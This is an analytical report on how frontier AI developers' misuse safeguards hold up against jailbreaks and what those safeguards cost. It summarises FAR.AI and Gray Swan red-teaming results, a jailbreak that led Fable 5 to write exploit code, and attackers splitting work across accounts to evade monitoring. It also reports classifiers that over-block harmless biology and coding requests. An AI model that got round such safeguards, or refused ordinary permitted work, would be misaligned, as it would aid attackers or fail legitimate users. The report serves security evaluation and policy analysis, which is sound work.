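The formula for attempts per combination is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen. FAR.AI calculates combinations tried by dividing the number of combinations by the sum of their weights, where each combination's weight w is the chance that it passes both the screen and the confirmation. Redundancy is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows as they overlap.

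Suppose there are 1,000 combinations, 5% pass the screen, the weights add up to 20, each attempt costs two cents and redundancy is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination and goes through 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 combinations. The total cost is $0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts on each of the 50 combinations and pay $206.

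With the real data, the estimate for Grok ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, excluding biology, where random search found nothing. Gemini's range is $307 to $581. The individual figures are uncertain because they depend on the method used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simple average and puts Grok's cyber domain at $24, which makes cyber look like its weakest area. Under the attacker model, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random attacks worked. The order of the models is more dependable, because Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest at every setting FAR.AI tried.

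When no attack succeeds, the weights add up to roughly zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. That overstates the result, because a search can miss rare successes. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). So if a sample of that size has no successes, FAR.AI can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. FAR.AI can't distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from zero with such a sample, and one in 100,000 would mean about 1,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

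FAR.AI therefore replaces the zero with three and reports the result, about $14,200, as a lower bound. Grok and Gemini get the same bound in biology as Claude and GPT, so the number partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The bound also applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. It includes the price of using the model but not the attacker's labour or the trouble of replacing closed accounts.

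A more skilled attacker would read each refusal, change the attack and try again. FAR.AI left out such adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much, though Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. The UK institute developed one of them, so its record of breaking everything it tried does not contradict FAR.AI's zeros. Gleave says that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but that it takes weeks.

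### Why biology holds better

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted random attacks in biology but failed in the other four domains. Expert-guided attacks in biology produced ten universal jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was either no better than Grok 4.3 or worse.

FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks suggests why. The team recorded what share of requests each company's system blocked before the model generated anything. The shares for technical requests are below, rounded to whole numbers.

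| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 3% | 20% | 6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 39% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies had strong input checks for biology. OpenAI had extended them to cyberattacks, and Anthropic to every area tested. Google clearly knew how to block dangerous requests but had hardly used input checks outside biology. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks even in chemistry and explosives, where its input check rarely fired, so its refusal training or later checks must have stopped them.

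Errors in the grading probably exaggerate biology's advantage. People checked 600 responses and found that the automatic graders had missed 33.3% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cyber, against 23.6% overall. At a miss rate of 33.3%, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires. The graders probably miss borderline answers more often than complete ones, so the effect on a strong attack would be smaller. The UK institute's result of five hours against ten minutes also shows an advantage for biology, and it doesn't depend on these graders.

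Gleave explains that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that a new safeguard needs about a year of refinement before it is ready for customers. Biology also has a clearer line between harmless and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international conventions already name the weapons agents. The sensitive knowledge is how to manufacture them, and ordinary industry uses much of that knowledge too.

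Safeguards that block every harmful request can also interfere with harmless ones, which FAR.AI did not measure because all its requests were harmful. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, and the system treated this as a biology question and switched to a less capable model. A company could get a perfect result on FAR.AI's leaderboard by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. A model gains points for answering the harmless requests, but refusing the harmful ones counts for more.

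### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI turned its collection of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get practical help with the weapons or cyberattacks in the test. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

Failing the standard is strong evidence of neglect, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would close the gaps. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over the user's, and testing jailbreaks in combination instead of one at a time. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure, because the standard covers only a few domains and only attacks that follow a fixed script.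 FAR.AI says that a model which passes may not be secure.

FAR.AI proposes that governments require the standard when they buy AI. It also sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that developers respond differently to such warnings. When FAR.AI showed one company what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, the company replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. He named neither company.

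### Newer models in Gray Swan's tests

By December, Google and OpenAI had newer models on the market. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt, whether one message or a longer conversation, gets past a model's safeguards. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts succeeded on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

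A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when attackers can easily try again. If attempts were independent, 20 tries at the chemical rate would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures, which raises the odds, and a developer may close the account, which lowers them.

Gray Swan and FAR.AI both place OpenAI ahead of Google, but Gray Swan's rates for the two developers differ by a factor of two to four, while FAR.AI's costs differ by a factor of at least 50. The gaps differ partly because Gray Swan counts single breaks, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of a domain. Google may also have improved its safeguards between the two models, though the tests are too different to establish that.

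All three of these newer models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, the reverse of what FAR.AI found. Gray Swan uses separate sets of questions for the two subjects, and the biology set may be harder to defend against. Or the companies may have extended the protection they first built for biology to chemistry.

Gray Swan also runs public contests with cash prizes. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Of these participants, 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model, and they succeeded 133 times each on average. This fits FAR.AI's finding that skill matters. Safeguards that stop most people may barely slow skilled attackers. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where 11.4% did.

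### Open-weight models

The UK institute found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That probably understates the difference, because developers cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. Davies saw much less progress where attackers can alter the weights.

FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break a model's safeguards. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it later used to write harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that methods that low-skill attackers could use succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged.

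Open weights do not fully explain this failure, because the old jailbreak also worked on the hosted model, where the host could have added a filter. DeepSeek apparently had not made the effort to fix a known weakness. A fair test of how much openness itself weakens safeguards would compare the same model with and without the safeguards its developer runs outside the model, as Meta did when it tested Muse Spark for cyber misuse.

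FAR.AI left open-weight models off its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers, since a determined attacker would do the same. This gives a realistic picture of what an attacker can get, but the results are of little use for judging an open model that a bank or hospital runs behind good filters.

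*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of autonomous agents. Those tests cover how agents behave while working for a user, so they add little to the evidence on misuse.

Gleave is more hopeful about removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Stripping out a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. Few developers filter this way, in Gleave's view, because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training.

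### Where Meta and Microsoft stand

FAR.AI did not test Meta's or Microsoft's models. Meta had a new model at the time, Muse Spark 1.1, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered alongside the new GPT and Grok. Independent results would matter most for Muse Spark Open, which came out three months later.

Meta judges the remaining risk from the first Muse Spark in its own assistant to be acceptable. Its best figure is a refusal rate above 90% on dangerous biology questions combined with well-known jailbreaks. This is hard to compare with FAR.AI's results because it is an average over attacks. If nine out of ten jailbreaks never worked and the tenth always did, the average refusal rate would be 90%, but an attacker who found the tenth would have a universal jailbreak.

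0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, based on continuous testing with known attacks, list Meta's Scout and Maverick as the two most jailbroken model families of the past six months. However, these are open-weight Llama 4 models from April 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how well Muse Spark resists jailbreaks.

Microsoft is difficult to rank because it sells other companies' models along with its own. FAR.AI tested every model through the developer's own service. The same model on Microsoft's cloud may also have Prompt Shields and other filters, and FAR.AI's numbers do not apply to that combination. They could understate the protection for a customer who turns on the strictest filters.

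### Why the rankings disagree

Anthropic's lead over most rivals appears in several kinds of test. Before FAR.AI's comparison, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models with weapons questions. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% of the time against a small model from the French company Mistral. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time across the ten models, whereas the four models FAR.AI compared refused nearly all direct requests. The two studies used different questions and models, but the leading companies seem to have dealt with the simplest route to misuse.

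Grok's position is much less settled. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31, behind two Claude models, but FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four models it tested. SpaceXAI may have strengthened the newer version, but the tests also measure different things. F5 explains that its score covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections that lead to harmful or forbidden output. A model can handle those well and still fail to resist a sustained attempt to get weapons instructions. F5 is also a security vendor, and its own red-teaming product supplies the scores.

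OpenAI's record varies too. 0DIN lists GPT as the third most jailbroken family, although GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried. 0DIN groups models by family, so older or weaker GPT models can make the newest one look less secure than it is. A company that sells several models can have one of the best-protected products on the market and another that is easy to break, and attackers can choose the weaker one.

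## What does a developer gain and lose by investing in safeguards?

Safeguards use a developer's computing power and staff time, delay its releases, and frustrate customers by blocking harmless requests. They can also help it win business customers and sell a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that computing power is one of the smaller losses. Its customers objected much more to blocked requests and to a new rule about storing their conversations. Safeguards also allowed Anthropic to offer one of its strongest models to the general public, though a US government order led it to withdraw the model for nearly three weeks in June.

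### Computing power

Classifiers check every conversation, so their cost grows with use. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that classifiers against biological weapons made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models. This cut into Anthropic's profit margins, but Amodei thought using the classifiers was the right thing to do.

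Amodei worried that rivals would choose differently. Only some other developers had classifiers, and nothing required them to keep them. A company could lower its costs by removing its classifiers, which would give its competitors a reason to do the same. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting its precautions even though all would be better off if none did. It is also a problem of externalities, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the transaction between a developer and its customers.

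Amodei thinks voluntary standards and outside testing may help, but that governments may have to act, first with transparency rules and later perhaps with laws aimed at biological weapons. Such laws could suit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals pay for protections it already has. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that favoured it. But Amodei's argument about costs doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and a rough calculation shows how tempting it could be for a developer to save money on safeguards.

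Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is an operating profit of about $1.85 billion. Suppose running its models cost half of revenue, or $8.4 billion, and classifiers accounted for 5% of the cost of running each model. The classifiers would then cost $420 million a quarter, and removing them would raise profit by more than a fifth.

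The temptation to drop classifiers shrinks as they get cheaper. If Anthropic's newest design needs 3.5% of the computing that the second version did, it adds about 0.8% to the cost of running a model. In the same example, that would be roughly $70 million a quarter, or 4% of profit. A company under pressure to cut prices might still want to save that money.

Amodei says companies may remove classifiers over time. A company can also save money while keeping a classifier, by choosing a smaller one, checking fewer conversations or never extending its checks to a new kind of harm. Customers would find any of these harder to notice than removal.

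### Harmless requests that get blocked

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how many false refusals a developer may accept to release a model. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

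Anthropic set its classifiers to catch some requests that it expected to be harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so someone who fools the classifier slightly may reach only harmless material that is close to the dangerous material. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier release, and admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

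Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, by Anthropic's count, fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varies widely between customers. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would see fallbacks constantly, while an accountant might never see one.

Falling back to a weaker model annoys customers less than a refusal because they still get an answer. This makes it easier for a developer to set a wide safety margin. However, a customer who pays for the strongest model and gets a weaker one may decide the strongest model isn't worth the price.

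In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much less likely to trigger it. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement gave no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement for honest users weakened protection against misuse.

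Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, which are among the most valuable uses of AI. To serve customers in these fields, the company runs a programme that verifies life science professionals and gives them access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Verification lets a developer block fewer legitimate researchers, but the developer has to pay people to check applicants' identities, and some applicants may lie.

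A safeguard can anger customers even if it affects few requests. On 10 June, Fortune (2026) reported complaints about a Fable restriction on work to develop advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the system applied it without telling users. The company apologised and made the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

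By September, Anthropic was advertising that its new models interrupted people less. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and evidently thought customers would welcome fewer interruptions.

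### Staff and release time

In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against cyber misuse. It moved people from other teams to do this, and so gave up whatever they would otherwise have built. Anthropic, outside organisations and government testers also spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks before the release.

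Money was probably not Anthropic's main constraint. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. Even with that much money, a company can't hire and train a large team of safeguard specialists in a month. A smaller developer may lack both the money and the people.

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than computing does. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group in April and spent the following months improving the safeguards for a general release. The company said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by further weeks or months. If a new model raised sales by a tenth from their third-quarter level, each month of delay would postpone about $560 million in sales. Some customers might buy later, but others would buy from a competitor.

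Anthropic avoided some of this delay by accepting more false refusals. It could start selling Fable to programmers and lawyers in June, while biologists waited for a better classifier. This made commercial sense and may also have been safer, since the early classifier blocked almost everything in the most dangerous field. This option is less attractive to a developer whose main customers work in the field it would have to block.

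### Stored conversations

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. Skilled attackers can split a job among many sessions and accounts, so each conversation looks harmless by itself. The developer has to store conversations long enough to compare them and see the pattern. Forrester notes that the new rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that retention "carries real costs for us with customers".

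Some buyers acted on their objections. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable because of the policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models and the strength of Astra. The effects of these three factors can't be separated, and Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the previous quarter.

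Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why data retention was so difficult for regulated businesses. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Other rules limit who may read confidential legal files or drug safety reports, so an Anthropic employee who needs to check a suspicious conversation may not be allowed to read it.

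OpenAI saw an opportunity and announced on 19 August that it was testing a system to detect misuse across related conversations without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal.

Anthropic announced its own solution about two weeks later, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store their conversations in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine the stored data for signs of serious misuse, then send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that in November, business customers gained the option of keeping the data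 on their own servers.

Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a thief uses a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were planning an attack, because the attacker would receive the warning. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, so the protection it offers depends partly on how carefully Anthropic chooses them.

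### What business customers want

The work on stored data is also some of the best evidence that business customers care about safeguards. Anthropic says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It takes more commitment for a bank's security staff to help design a monitoring system than for a company to praise a supplier in a press release.

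The design of Anthropic's safeguard helped determine whether Wells Fargo could use its models. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said that keeping custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection lets the bank use frontier models and still meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators.

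But the banks bargained mainly for control of their own data. They accepted monitoring partly because it can reveal stolen passwords and attacks on their own systems. This is not evidence that a bank would pay more for a model that is harder to use for making nerve gas. Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, so it has to earn its return by selling more access to Claude.

In a survey of 820 respondents in the first half of 2026, reliability was the leading concern, followed by privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Safeguards against misuse by a model's own users would address only some of these concerns.

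Anthropic has promoted itself as the safety-conscious developer for years. The State of AI argues that talking about extreme risks helped the company stand out at little expense. That is plausible, but buyers can rarely tell how well a classifier works, so this reputation gives Anthropic only a weak commercial reason to improve its classifiers.

### Public contracts, legal exposure and recruitment

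A government can punish a developer for restricting dangerous uses, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude control of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States.

When the two sides failed to agree, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American business. The label barred the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. In August a court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

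The contract exclusions Anthropic wanted would have limited what the government itself could do, and a developer could accept the Pentagon's terms while keeping strong classifiers against criminals. Still, the dispute shows that a developer can't count on a reputation for caution to win public contracts. Governments could reward safeguards more directly by adopting FAR.AI's proposal to make its minimum standard a condition of purchase.

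Safeguards could also reduce a developer's legal risk. If a victim sued after an attack, records of tests and blocked requests could help the developer show that it had taken reasonable precautions. But test records can also show that the developer knew about a danger, which could help the victim if the developer did little about it. Investing in safeguards probably lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit mainly when the developer acts on what its tests find.

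Anthropic has had to warn investors, in its October filing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The State of AI points out that such warnings have legal consequences that ordinary publicity does not, because a company can be liable for what it tells prospective investors.

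Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's commitment to safety as a reason for its unusual structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others and its public purpose. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force the company to cut safeguards for profit. Mowshowitz thinks the filing nonetheless understates Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, the company may have expected investors to dislike those costs.

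A reputation for safety can also help a developer hire, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The State of AI describes one employee, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and later resigned. Coxon considered the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. People who join for this reason may accept lower pay, but they may also leave if they think the company has stopped putting safety first.

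### Selling a stronger model

The clearest commercial gain from Anthropic's safeguards was Fable. Anthropic had said models as capable as Mythos were too dangerous for general release. It gave Mythos first to 12 partners, then to about 40 more American companies, and later to a longer list that included many foreign organisations. Fable was the same underlying model with added safeguards, which meant Anthropic could offer it to hundreds of millions of people.

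This gives a developer a reason to invest even if its customers don't care about misuse. In the example above, a model that raised sales by a tenth would bring in $1.68 billion a quarter, four times the cost of even the more expensive classifiers. A full comparison would also include staff, false refusals and the cost of running the new model. Still, safeguards can pay for themselves if they allow a developer to release a model generally instead of to a few hundred customers.

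The incentive to invest in safeguards depends on the developer believing that it can't release the model without them. A company with weaker rules could sell a similar model immediately and save the cost of the safeguards. Its main risks would then be an attack that damaged its reputation, a lawsuit or government intervention.

### How Anthropic lost and regained Fable 5

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor before Fable's release. Besides the Pentagon dispute, officials were unhappy about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos. The government had approved 111, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied having any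 such links. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Within days of Fable's launch on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with White House officials and then with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

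The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. It gave the company 90 minutes, according to Herrera and Nolan. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

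Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models remained available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

Anthropic complied but objected to the order. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic added that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

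Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but talks were deadlocked by 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the interruption lasted three weeks.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not give a figure. Because programming is one of Claude's main uses, even a small increase could interrupt many paying customers.

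The company also promised to give the government earlier access to the most capable models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks.

### Amazon's role

Amazon had much to lose from the suspension. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Deliberately trying to damage Anthropic to help its own models would therefore have been expensive for Amazon.

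Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan the account most favourable to Jassy. They said Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call arranged to discuss another subject, and that White House officials encouraged him to contact Bessent. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Amazon said publicly that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, but declined to describe the discussions in detail.

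Other accounts describe Amazon's warning as one of several causes. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* describes warnings from other technology executives too, and reports that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government issued its order. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat. Both could be true if Anthropic refused in the final hours before the order.

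*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports fears of unauthorised Chinese access. If officials were already considering export controls because of China, Amazon's report may have been more an opportunity to act than their reason for acting. Without the government's full evidence, it is hard to tell how much the jailbreak itself mattered.

### Did weak safeguards cause the suspension?

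On one reading of the case, a developer can now lose its product if its safeguards are too weak. Someone found a way around Fable's protections, officials considered the result dangerous, and Anthropic lost its newest models within a day. The government restored them after Anthropic trained a better classifier. Any developer with a similar model would have reason to spend more on safeguards before its next launch.

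But Fable's safeguards were not weak compared with those of its rivals. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. FAR.AI later found Fable far harder to break than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it probably tested Fable with the new classifier in place. The June order applied only to Anthropic's two models.

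Critics therefore saw the penalty as arbitrary. Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. If a Chinese model gives the same help, restricting Fable does little to keep that help from foreign attackers.

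Security experts made similar criticisms at the time. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware. He thought the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack, since people or AI models would eventually find the vulnerabilities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, questioned the order's legal basis, because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

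The government's position is easier to defend than Anthropic's comparison suggests. GPT-5.5 and Fable may have given the same answer in this case, but Fable had a much more capable model behind its classifiers. A slightly broader jailbreak could have exposed abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked, and Anthropic itself had publicly warned how dangerous those abilities were. Officials who heard about the jailbreak on 11 June could not have known by the next day how far it could be extended, so a temporary restriction might have seemed prudent.

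That argument would better justify an urgent investigation than a 90-minute deadline and a letter that, according to Anthropic, did not explain the specific concern. The later tests also support Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak never reached the most dangerous abilities. But Anthropic made the comparisons itself, and they concern the examples in Amazon's report, so they can't show everything the technique might have achieved with more work.

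The evidence fits the arbitrary reading better, at least for this jailbreak. The penalty seems to have depended more on the model's capability and Anthropic's bad relations with the government than on the quality of its safeguards. Developers can still draw a practical lesson from the first reading, because a minor jailbreak can be enough to get a very capable model taken off the market.

This gives developers a strong reason to invest, though not always in the protections that would prevent the most harm. Anthropic's new classifier blocked a technique that, according to Anthropic, had exposed only routine defensive work, and it also wrongly refused more requests from honest programmers. A developer might also respond by delaying a strong model or describing its dangers less openly. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would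 cost it billions in revenue.

Closer cooperation with the government may reduce this risk, which is presumably one reason Anthropic promised earlier access and joint research. But it can't remove the risk. Anthropic had already worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order still came three days after the launch.

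## When should competition raise safety investment, and when should it lower it?

Competition should raise safety investment when a company that adds safeguards wins enough business from its rivals to pay for them. It should lower investment when safeguards drive customers to rivals, or when they delay a release and the first company to finish takes most of the market. In each case, companies consider their own profits and leave out most of the harm an attack would do to other people.

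A hypothetical game shows when competition raises safety investment and when it lowers it. Two firms sell similar AI models, and each earns 100 if neither has safeguards. Safeguards cost a firm 5. If only one firm has them, it gains g in sales from its rival. g is positive if customers prefer a protected model, and negative if false refusals bother them more than the protection appeals to them.

If its rival has no safeguards, a firm earns 95 + g by investing in them and 100 by not investing. If its rival has safeguards, the firm earns 95 by investing and 100 − g by not investing. In either case, investing pays only if g is greater than 5, so the firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

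Suppose g is 8. A firm that invested alone would earn 103 and leave its rival with 92, so both invest. Neither then has an advantage, and each earns 95, less than the 100 each would have earned if they had agreed not to invest. Competition raises investment in this case, and an agreement between the firms would lower it. Agreements between rivals can therefore reduce protection as well as increase it.

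If g is −4, a firm that invests alone earns 91 while its rival earns 104, so neither invests. Rivalry is only part of the reason, because neither firm would invest at g = 0 either. A monopolist that gained nothing from safeguards would also choose not to spend the 5.

Anthropic's experience suggests that g depends on the safeguard and the customer. Banks wanted monitoring that could catch stolen passwords, while biologists had little use for a model that blocked most of their questions.

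### Harm to people outside the market

Suppose that misuse costs outsiders 30 whenever at least one of the two models is unprotected. Sales that move from one firm to the other don't change total welfare, so g drops out. If both firms invest, total welfare is 95 + 95 = 190. If neither does, it is 200 − 30 = 170. If only one invests, it is 195 − 30 = 165.

Everyone together is better off by 20 when both firms invest, but the 30 in avoided harm is an externality, so it never appears in either firm's accounts. When g is 8, the firms reach the best outcome anyway, because their customers happen to want what protects outsiders. When g is −4, each firm saves the 5 by not investing, and would do so even if the harm were 3,000.

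A government could change this with a fine. If each unprotected firm has to pay f, a firm invests when g + f is greater than 5. At g = −4, any fine above 9 is enough, which is less than a third of the harm. A lawsuit, or a rule that kept a firm from selling its best model without safeguards, would work the same way. But the penalty has to depend on the safeguards. If a firm expects the penalty whether or not it invests, the penalty doesn't affect its decision. An arbitrary suspension, like the one Anthropic suffered in June, has this problem.

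### When attackers can switch models

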